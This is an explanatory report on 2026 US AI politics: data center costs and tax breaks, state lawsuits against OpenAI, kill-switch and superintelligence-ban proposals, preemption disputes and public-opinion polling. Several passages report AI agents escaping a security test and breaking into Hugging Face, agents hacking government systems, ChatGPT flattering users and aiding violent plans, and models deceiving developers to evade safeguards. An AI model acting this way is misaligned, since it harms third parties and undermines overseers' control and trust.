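Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal spent a year asking companies who was paying for AI data centers. Their staff examined Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix by requesting information and interviewing employees. The senators' report, published in October, less than a month before the midterms, concluded that major technology firms were misleading the public about the data centers' costs and benefits, according to *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026).

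None of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all the energy infrastructure that would not be needed without its data centers, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Popli's article. The companies said they would cover the direct cost of serving their sites but argued that new power plants and lines could also benefit other customers.

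All seven companies are on the White House's list of organizations backing the pledge, so they have promised to pay for what their data centers require, but they reject the senators' broader definition of what that includes. In an earlier letter released by Senator Warren's office, Google told the senators that it paid for the new grid equipment its growth required so that residents did not have to. That claim could be true of a substation beside a Google site without settling who pays for a power plant 50 miles away.

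The companies' argument has some merit, since a new line can make the grid more reliable for everybody, and it seems fair for people who benefit to pay something. But the utility would not have built the line at that time without the data center, and households did not ask for it. The companies also have an incentive to overstate how much other people gain.

The investigators cited Richland Parish, Louisiana, where the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant. Analysts thought the main reason for the deal was a $50 billion data center that Meta plans, which would use 4,500 megawatts, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denied that its project was responsible for the cost. Meta would be at least partly right if Entergy needed the plant anyway, but that is hard to believe given how much power the data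 center would use.

The report also looked at jobs, which developers emphasize when they ask for tax breaks. Some companies said a data center has about one permanent employee for every megawatt it needs. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site, which would use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would employ about 100 people after construction. Several companies refused to provide full data on permanent jobs, so the senators could not check how widely this ratio holds.

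Secrecy agreements make such claims harder to check because they can prevent mayors, council members and state officials from revealing the details of a deal, including which company will use the building (American Economic Liberties Project, 2025). Companies often want secrecy while they buy land, since sellers raise their prices when they know the buyer is Google. But an agreement that also hides tax breaks or electricity rates leaves residents unable to tell what they are paying for.

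The investigators found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had regularly sought nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft said it would stop requiring them from local governments, and Amazon announced a similar policy. Google and Meta did not agree to give them up at the local level. Warren said in a press release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the companies "Will Continue Using NDAs and Seeking Tax Breaks," which leaves out Microsoft's and Amazon's concessions.

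The three senators are not neutral, and the report was useful to their party in an election year. The finding about infrastructure is still fairly strong because it comes from the companies' own answers. The Louisiana estimate is weaker, since it depends on the analysts' view of why Entergy wanted the plant.

### State tax exemptions

Residents can also pay for data centers through their taxes. Forty states offer subsidies, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies state budgets. The most common subsidy exempts equipment from sales tax. This can be worth more to a developer than a property tax break because the computers cost so much. Warren and her colleagues estimated that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, account for about 39 percent of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center. Texas charges a state sales tax of 6.25 percent, so it gives up $62.5 million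 for every $1 billion of exempt chips. Owners replace their chips every few years, and the state can lose the tax again each time.

Ten states each lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks. The full cost is unknown because at least 14 states do not publish their losses. According to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed*, the watchdog group Good Jobs First found that 36 states have subsidies designed for data centers but only 11 name the companies that receive them.

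Texas has one of the most expensive exemptions. Ruddock cited a Good Jobs First estimate that it would cost nearly $3.3 billion, but didn't give the period. The advocacy group Public Citizen put the cost at $1.1 billion in 2025 and $3.2 billion in the state's two-year 2026–27 budget. The $3.3 billion almost certainly refers to the same two years. That makes the annual cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 50% more than in 2025.

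These sums are the tax that companies would have owed on the equipment they buy. Repeal would raise less than this if it led some of them to build in another state. They would probably not all leave, but nobody knows how many would have come without the exemption.

Public Citizen wants the Texas legislature to end the state's tax break for data centers, limit local tax deals and give counties more authority over the projects. Counties have few ways to regulate data centers, so some offer tax breaks in exchange for conditions they can't impose by law. At least 28 counties have asked the legislature for more authority.

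Politicians in both parties support repealing the tax break. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the state's Senate race in November, called for repeal during his campaign, but as a U.S. senator he will have no vote on Texas taxes. Both candidates for governor, Hinojosa and Abbott, also came out against the tax break. Many rural Texans resent the subsidies because they have heard there is no money for their schools. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," Matthew Rodriguez, a co-founder of the Amanecer People's Project in El Paso, told Ruddock.

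Some companies have started to turn down tax breaks. In early 2026 Microsoft declined all property tax reductions for its project in St. Joseph County, Indiana, according to Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026). Hawley's No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act would limit only certain incentives in low-income communities, so the Texas exemption is mainly up to the state legislature. If the legislature repeals the exemption, it will also have to decide whether data centers that already have it can keep it. Letting them keep it would avoid lawsuits, but the state would recover little money at first.

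## Political responses on chatbots, jobs and dangerous AI

Towns can block a data center by refusing to rezone land, but they have almost no say over what chatbots tell teenagers. People who worried about children, jobs or AI that escapes human control had to turn to state officials and Congress. In October, eight states went to court under existing laws. At that point, Congress had not passed the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

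### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, though seven of the eight are Republicans.

The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive customers. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about risks it knew of. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "hurting kids"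 and "lying to Iowans."

Under this theory, an attorney general generally has to show only that a company's conduct or claims were likely to mislead people. This avoids a hard argument about causes. Parents who sue over a suicide have to show that ChatGPT contributed to it, and the company can point to other possible causes in the child's life.

New Mexico had used the same kind of law to win its $375 million verdict against Meta in March. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* puts the total won from Meta with this approach at $942 million. Meta also agreed to a much larger settlement over children's safety. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, put it at $18 billion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gave $16.7 billion and raised the possibility of bankruptcy for OpenAI. Talk of bankruptcy seems premature,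 because the eight states suing OpenAI have only about 7 percent of the country's population, while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI models that improve themselves unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, Xinhua reported. Such an order would affect people far beyond one state, because OpenAI develops its models for customers everywhere. Judges may hesitate to grant it in a case about misleading consumers, because self-improving AI research has little to do with whether a chatbot flatters teenagers.

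OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," such as parental controls and break reminders, that many rival products lack. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida became the first state to sue it. The company said no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company." These measures may protect teenagers from now on, but they don't address the claim that OpenAI misled people earlier or the allegations about adults.

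### Jobs and a share of the gains

Hawley's job-reporting bill would count the workers AI displaces. Abdul El-Sayed, the Michigan Democrat who beat Mike Rogers for the Senate, wanted to give the public a share of the profits from AI. He made the proposal during the Democratic primary, in which his rivals favored guardrails for the industry (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). By September he wanted to regulate AI companies like public utilities (Roth, 2026, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*).

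Under his plan, the American people would own 50 percent of the companies that develop the most advanced AI and receive an "AI dividend." Democratically appointed members would hold a majority on each company's board, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their AI laboratories.

The dividend would be small unless AI became enormously profitable. If it came from the public's half of the shares, each American would receive about $15 for every $10 billion the companies distributed. To pay each person $1,000 a year, the companies would have to distribute about $680 billion annually, far more than any single company earns. Public ownership could also weaken regulation, since a government that owns half of an AI company gains when the company grows. El-Sayed presumably intends the appointed board to address this. The plan was part of his campaign platform, not a bill, and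 he will not have a vote in the Senate until January.

Proposals on retraining have been less ambitious. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered workforce development and AI literacy as well as the safety of powerful models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, centers on safety.

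The governors began with research. The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* announced a roadmap, due by November 2026, that would survey existing policies and give governors options to consider. Its *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership* describes a joint effort with RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to help workers adapt to AI. The $1 million comes to about $20,000 per state, which can pay for advice on a retraining program but not for the program itself.

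### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario." In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) defined this as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

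The bill came a few days after an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent got out of control in a security test and caused a break-in at the AI startup Hugging Face, Rozen reported. Lieu called the bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for dealing with a model that escapes its safeguards.

A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and an agent can break into another company's computers long before an official in Washington hears about it. The developer also can't switch off copies it doesn't control, such as stolen ones or those users have downloaded to their own machines. Still, the requirement would be a small burden for a well-run company, and it would settle in advance who may order a shutdown. Like Hawley's bills, this one will expire in early January unless it passes first.

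### El-Sayed's call to ban superintelligent AI

El-Sayed wanted to stop dangerous AI systems before anyone built them. *AI Under Control* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), which his campaign published three weeks before the election, cites the Hugging Face breach and two other incidents. In one, OpenAI agents meddled with the websites of the Education and Commerce Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the other, AI agents hacked the Australian government's public health system.

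His plan would freeze the training and release of the most powerful AI systems and pause new AI data centers. Independent scientists would have to certify that AI was safe before development could resume. He would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control." The ban would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

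A new cabinet-level agency, funded by industry fees, could inspect laboratories and block releases. Developers would have 24 hours to tell the government when a system escaped its test environment or deceived its testers. El-Sayed also backed a kill switch, but he wanted regular drills and a requirement that cloud companies cut off a dangerous model's access to their computers. That would partly close the gap in Lieu and Moran's approach.

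Much of this builds on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

El-Sayed's best argument is that an AI company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, while a law would stop all the American companies at once. The heads of the largest companies have warned that they could lose control of the technology and that the industry should slow down. But a law would not stop laboratories in China. His platform would also make an American pause very hard to end, because he wanted guardrails that ensure "all risks to human safety are eliminated," a standard no regulator applies to cars or medicines.

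The definition of superintelligence is also a problem. An agent that broke out of a security test has arguably already escaped human control, so a strict reading could ban systems that companies are using now. A looser reading would leave regulators to guess which future model might escape. According to El-Sayed's campaign, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and Rogers called the concerns "fearmongering," but neither response addresses the incidents El-Sayed cited.

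### The dispute over state AI laws

While members of Congress proposed new rules, the White House tried to get rid of state ones through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the administration argued that a patchwork of state rules could be costly to follow, interfere with interstate commerce and slow innovation. A company that sells the same model in every state has to follow the strictest state's rules or make several versions. Much of the industry agreed with the administration, and super PACs with AI money fought over preemption in the midterms.

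After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order. The order, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

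An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

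The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it before any court could rule. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, mainly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not the only reason, since the legislature had amended the law before.

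Other states kept legislating, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Republicans had joined Democrats in opposing preemption from the start. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). The national association of state legislatures and groups representing cities and mayors responded to Trump's order by citing bipartisan laws that protected children, prevented fraud and safeguarded privacy (NASCIO, *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*). Because Congress had written few rules of its own, a broad ban would have left many of these problems unregulated.

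On November 22, 2026, the governors' association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states protect their residents and decide how people and organizations may use AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, and Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, were among the leaders of the effort. They wanted independent safety reviews of advanced models and urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

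### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan spent the year looking for a compromise. Their June draft would have restricted state laws for three years. Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state safety laws that the draft would make federal. In return for these limits on states, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models, up from $15 million. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

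The more specific FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The eight suits against OpenAI would probably survive under those exceptions, though perhaps not the demands about self-improving models.

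According to a July summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would write the federal rules and license private organizations to check developers' work. Developers would report incidents such as the theft of a model, loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards.

On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary with a different approach, "floor preemption." If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, an ordinary federal ceiling would prevent a state from requiring a report within 24 hours. A floor would allow the state's shorter deadline and override only deadlines longer than 72 hours. Many laws are harder to compare than time limits. If a state requires an outside audit and the federal law requires more disclosure, someone has to decide which protects people better.

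A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, so the industry would lose much of the uniformity it wanted, and Trump could veto the bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted preemption in either form, leaving the question to the new Congress in January.

### The White House Accord

Trump also asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29 he met AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is therefore not about the kind of AI that El-Sayed would ban. Six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest builders of data centers, did not sign.

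The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an independent auditor to assess whether the controls were effective. Each would also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility that these steps would later become law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to watch over the effort. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more cautious, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

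Outside audits could uncover problems that a company's own staff had missed or chosen not to report. But the directors who read the audit reports have a duty to shareholders, and the steps that Rugaber and colleagues described don't require anyone to publish the reports. A company that ignored the accord would face no set penalty. The promises might still matter in court, because a company that advertises safety controls it doesn't have could be deceiving its customers, which is what the eight states accuse OpenAI of doing.

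### The rules that bind companies now

In early December, most of the rules with legal force come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like OpenAI. The steps in the accord that the Associated Press described include no equivalent duty to report.

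State consumer protection laws already apply to OpenAI too, but it is still unclear what they require of a chatbot. The eight suits could settle that question state by state. Trump's executive order binds only federal officials, who can sue a state or withhold money from it but cannot excuse a company from obeying state laws.

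## The industry's claim that AI would become popular

AI executives long expected most Americans to like what their companies were building, which would have reduced the pressure for new laws. The Journal's May article said the executives had claimed "that their technology would gain popularity by improving people's lives," in a passage that Political Wire excerpted.

Few industry leaders said simply that AI would become popular. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, gave a conditional version in Davos on January 20, 2026. He said AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless their products improved things like health and education, according to TechRadar. Sam Altman of OpenAI sounded more confident. "We want to flood the world with intelligence," he said in March, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital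 balance*. In February he had called the public's embrace of AI "surprisingly slow" given what was possible, according to Futurism. That remark makes sense only if he expected useful products to win people over. Executives at several leading laboratories told Axios that the public's negative opinions surprised them.

For the claim to come true, people must first use AI, benefit from it, notice the benefit, and credit AI for it. They must then come to approve of AI in general, and eventually of the companies and data centers that supply it. A nurse might value a tool that writes up her notes, yet still fear for her daughter's job and object to a data center down the road.

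### More use without more approval

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026). According to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults was conducted on June 22–28.

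Use of AI grew quickly in the same years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 18% in 2023. Pew changed the question's wording slightly, but not enough to explain such a large rise.

Almost all of the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, so the public didn't become less worried as ChatGPT more than doubled its share of users. Pew's results don't show the sudden souring that pollsters described to the Journal in May 2026.

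Overall concern held steady, but it changed considerably within age groups. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Some middle-aged people may have warmed to AI as they got used to it, but opinion has worsened most among young adults, who use chatbots more than older people do. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, found a similar pattern in Gallup's 2025 and 2026 results for Generation Z. The share who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who used it at least rarely changed little, from 79% to 81%.

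In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults conducted March 19–23, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The industry's claim should be strongest on this question because it concerns people's own lives. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

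The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, 2026, repeating questions it had asked in February and March. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area had risen by 12 points, but their expectations of AI's effect on the country had hardly changed, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

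| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
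| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Public opinion worsened in 2025 and 2026 on AI's effect on jobs and daily life and on nearby data centers, but hardly changed on AI in general. AI did not become clearly more popular on any of these questions.

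Party loyalty also affects the answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These shifts more likely happened because a Republican president was championing the industry than because AI's usefulness to either group had changed.

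AI also came to matter more to voters, though from a low base. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks it 29th of 39 issues. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that this still put it ahead of guns, climate change and abortion.

Blue Rose helps Democrats choose their messages. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions. It pointed out that Blue Rose had tested an advertisement claiming, with no credible basis, that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The criticism is fair, but it mainly concerns the policy questions and the advertisement, not the ranking.

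ITIF also complained that Blue Rose had buried its most balanced result, in which 44% of respondents were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole," 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. Many people apparently expect the technology to improve without expecting society to benefit.

### People who use AI and people who don't

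The best evidence for the industry's claim is that people who use AI are less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of those who used it many times or almost every day. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion.

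This doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it, since people who already like it are more likely to try it. The Next Web (2026) reported that 60% of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they weren't interested.

Even if chatbot use accounted for the whole difference between users' and non-users' views, wider use would change national opinion slowly. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If the additional 16% of adults all moved from the views of Annenberg's non-users to those of its heavy users, the share of Americans expecting harm would fall by about 4 points. One bad year of layoffs and rising bills could easily cancel that out.

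In Pew's survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Half of the adults didn't use chatbots at all, so the 30% amounts to roughly three in five users. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive.

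Using AI more doesn't always mean liking it, because some people use it only because they feel they have to. A 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina said she needed to learn it to compete for jobs even if it conflicted with her ethics, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

Technology founders, who have the most to gain from AI, are much keener on it. In Gregory Ferenstein's poll with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, 77% of them thought America should accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible. About half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats agreed, according to JL's reprint of the Journal's article. The press accounts give no dates or sample sizes for the poll, and the poll can't show a trend. The result is consistent with the idea that people approve of AI when they benefit from it, but founders also have money at stake,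 and most voters will never own an AI company.

Approval of AI does not carry over to data centers. Annenberg found that 64% of people who don't use AI opposed new data centers in their area, as did 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users. A chatbot works just as well from a data center three states away, so even someone who uses it every day may have no reason to want a data center nearby.

### Who opposes data centers

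From March 2 to 18, before the shooting in Indianapolis and the election in Festus, Gallup asked Americans for the first time whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Gallup, 2026), published in May, reports that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly and 23% somewhat.

Other pollsters got similar results. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed and 24% in favor that same month, and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed 3,200 people, found about 65% opposed. Annenberg's 61% is lower, probably because a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a survey of 2,702 registered voters in early April, also found that opposition had grown.

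The exception is a poll by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI laboratories. It surveyed 6,872 registered voters on May 10–20 and found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Allowing neutral answers can't explain the difference, since Annenberg also allowed them and found only 14% in support. The other polls' results are much closer to one another than to Milltown's. Even in Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one.

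Milltown's best-known finding, as reported by Axios, is that 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. The firm did not measure where opponents lived, but *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* by Bove (2026) turned the finding into a headline about where they "actually live." The same article cites Pew's estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many opponents must live closer to one than they realize.

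Still, most opponents are clearly not objecting to a data center near them. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, thought that they had come to see data centers as the embodiment of AI. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove. That is probably true of some activists, but Annenberg's results make it doubtful as a general explanation. Opposition to data centers grew by 12 points, but opinion of AI did not worsen, as it should have if people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI.

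Opposition to data centers also depends on the terms. In July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to choose among three views in a poll for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 14% said communities should support data centers, 29% said communities should limit them, and 42% saw benefits but wanted energy disclosure and stronger rules to protect residents. The third view was an attractive compromise, and it suited ARI. But a company that accepted such rules might face less opposition than Gallup's 71% suggests.

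### Opinion in other countries

The industry's claim seems better supported outside the United States. Across the countries that the polling firm Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Report Highlights Growing Disconnect Between AI Insiders and Everyone Else* (2026). But the share who said AI made them nervous also rose, from 50% to 52%.

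An earlier Stanford report found that over 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic about AI and as the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Europeans were skeptical, like Americans.

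People in Singapore and Ohio can use much the same chatbots, so the quality of the products can't explain these differences. Trust in government may explain part of them. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. People whose incomes have risen quickly along with new technology may also expect AI to make them richer, while many Americans remember factories closing.

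### "Doomers" and "cave people"

The companies had several explanations for AI's unpopularity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in January that "doomers" had spread a negative narrative that was "extremely hurtful," Futurism reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the Journal that doomers, lingering anger at social media companies and negative coverage had all contributed to the public's mood. He said anyone who constantly talked about AI in frightening terms was "going to drive fear."

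A month earlier, Lehane had also criticized the optimists, who promised that everyone would soon be painting watercolors in a beachside home (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*).

The doomers' main fear is widespread. Blue Rose found in January that 69% of Americans thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But this fear isn't the main reason people give for opposing data centers. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their view in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

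Annenberg's survey also casts doubt on the role of negative coverage. After accounting for people's use of AI, the researchers found that those who had heard more about AI were no more or less negative about it than those who had heard little. If frightening news stories were the main cause of negative views, the people who had heard the most should have been the most worried. This isn't decisive, since frightening stories can reach people who don't follow the news.

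Lehane's point about social media is harder to dismiss. A CNBC poll found that more than two-thirds of adults aged 18 to 34 distrusted each of seven technology executives to expand AI responsibly, Common Dreams reported. They included Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook and Instagram, but also Huang and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have never run a social network. The distrust may have spread from social media to the whole industry. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of "the history of technology over the last 20 years." But this doesn't excuse the companies, since some of them built the social networks.

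At a data center conference in Washington, one executive said the industry faced "cave people" who oppose all development, probably a play on CAVE, developers' old acronym for "citizens against virtually everything." Gallup's March survey contradicts this claim. When asked identically worded questions, 71% of respondents opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

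Ernest Popescu, whose company is developing the Indianapolis data center that Ron Gibson supported, was more self-critical. "There's a disconnect between what we're saying and what is happening out there," he told the same conference.

By August, Altman agreed. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he told Time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Clearly, people hate data centers*). He said on a podcast that the industry had explained AI's benefits poorly, though he thought some skepticism of rapid change was healthy (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*). He told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating (Deccan Chronicle, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*).

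Poor communication does not seem to be the whole problem, because people who felt they knew more about AI were more worried. Quinnipiac found that half of those who felt they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited, so knowledge seems to strengthen feelings in both directions.

### The industry's own warnings

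Some of the most frightening predictions came from AI companies' own executives. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In March 2026 Altman complained that companies blamed AI for layoffs "whether or not it really is about AI," then told the same audience to expect "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said such executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public."

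The timing fits Sacks's complaint. Quinnipiac's first poll, a month before Amodei's forecast, found that 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and eleven months later 70% did. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, according to the consulting firm KPMG, roughly half of workers now name losing their job to AI as one of their main fears, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

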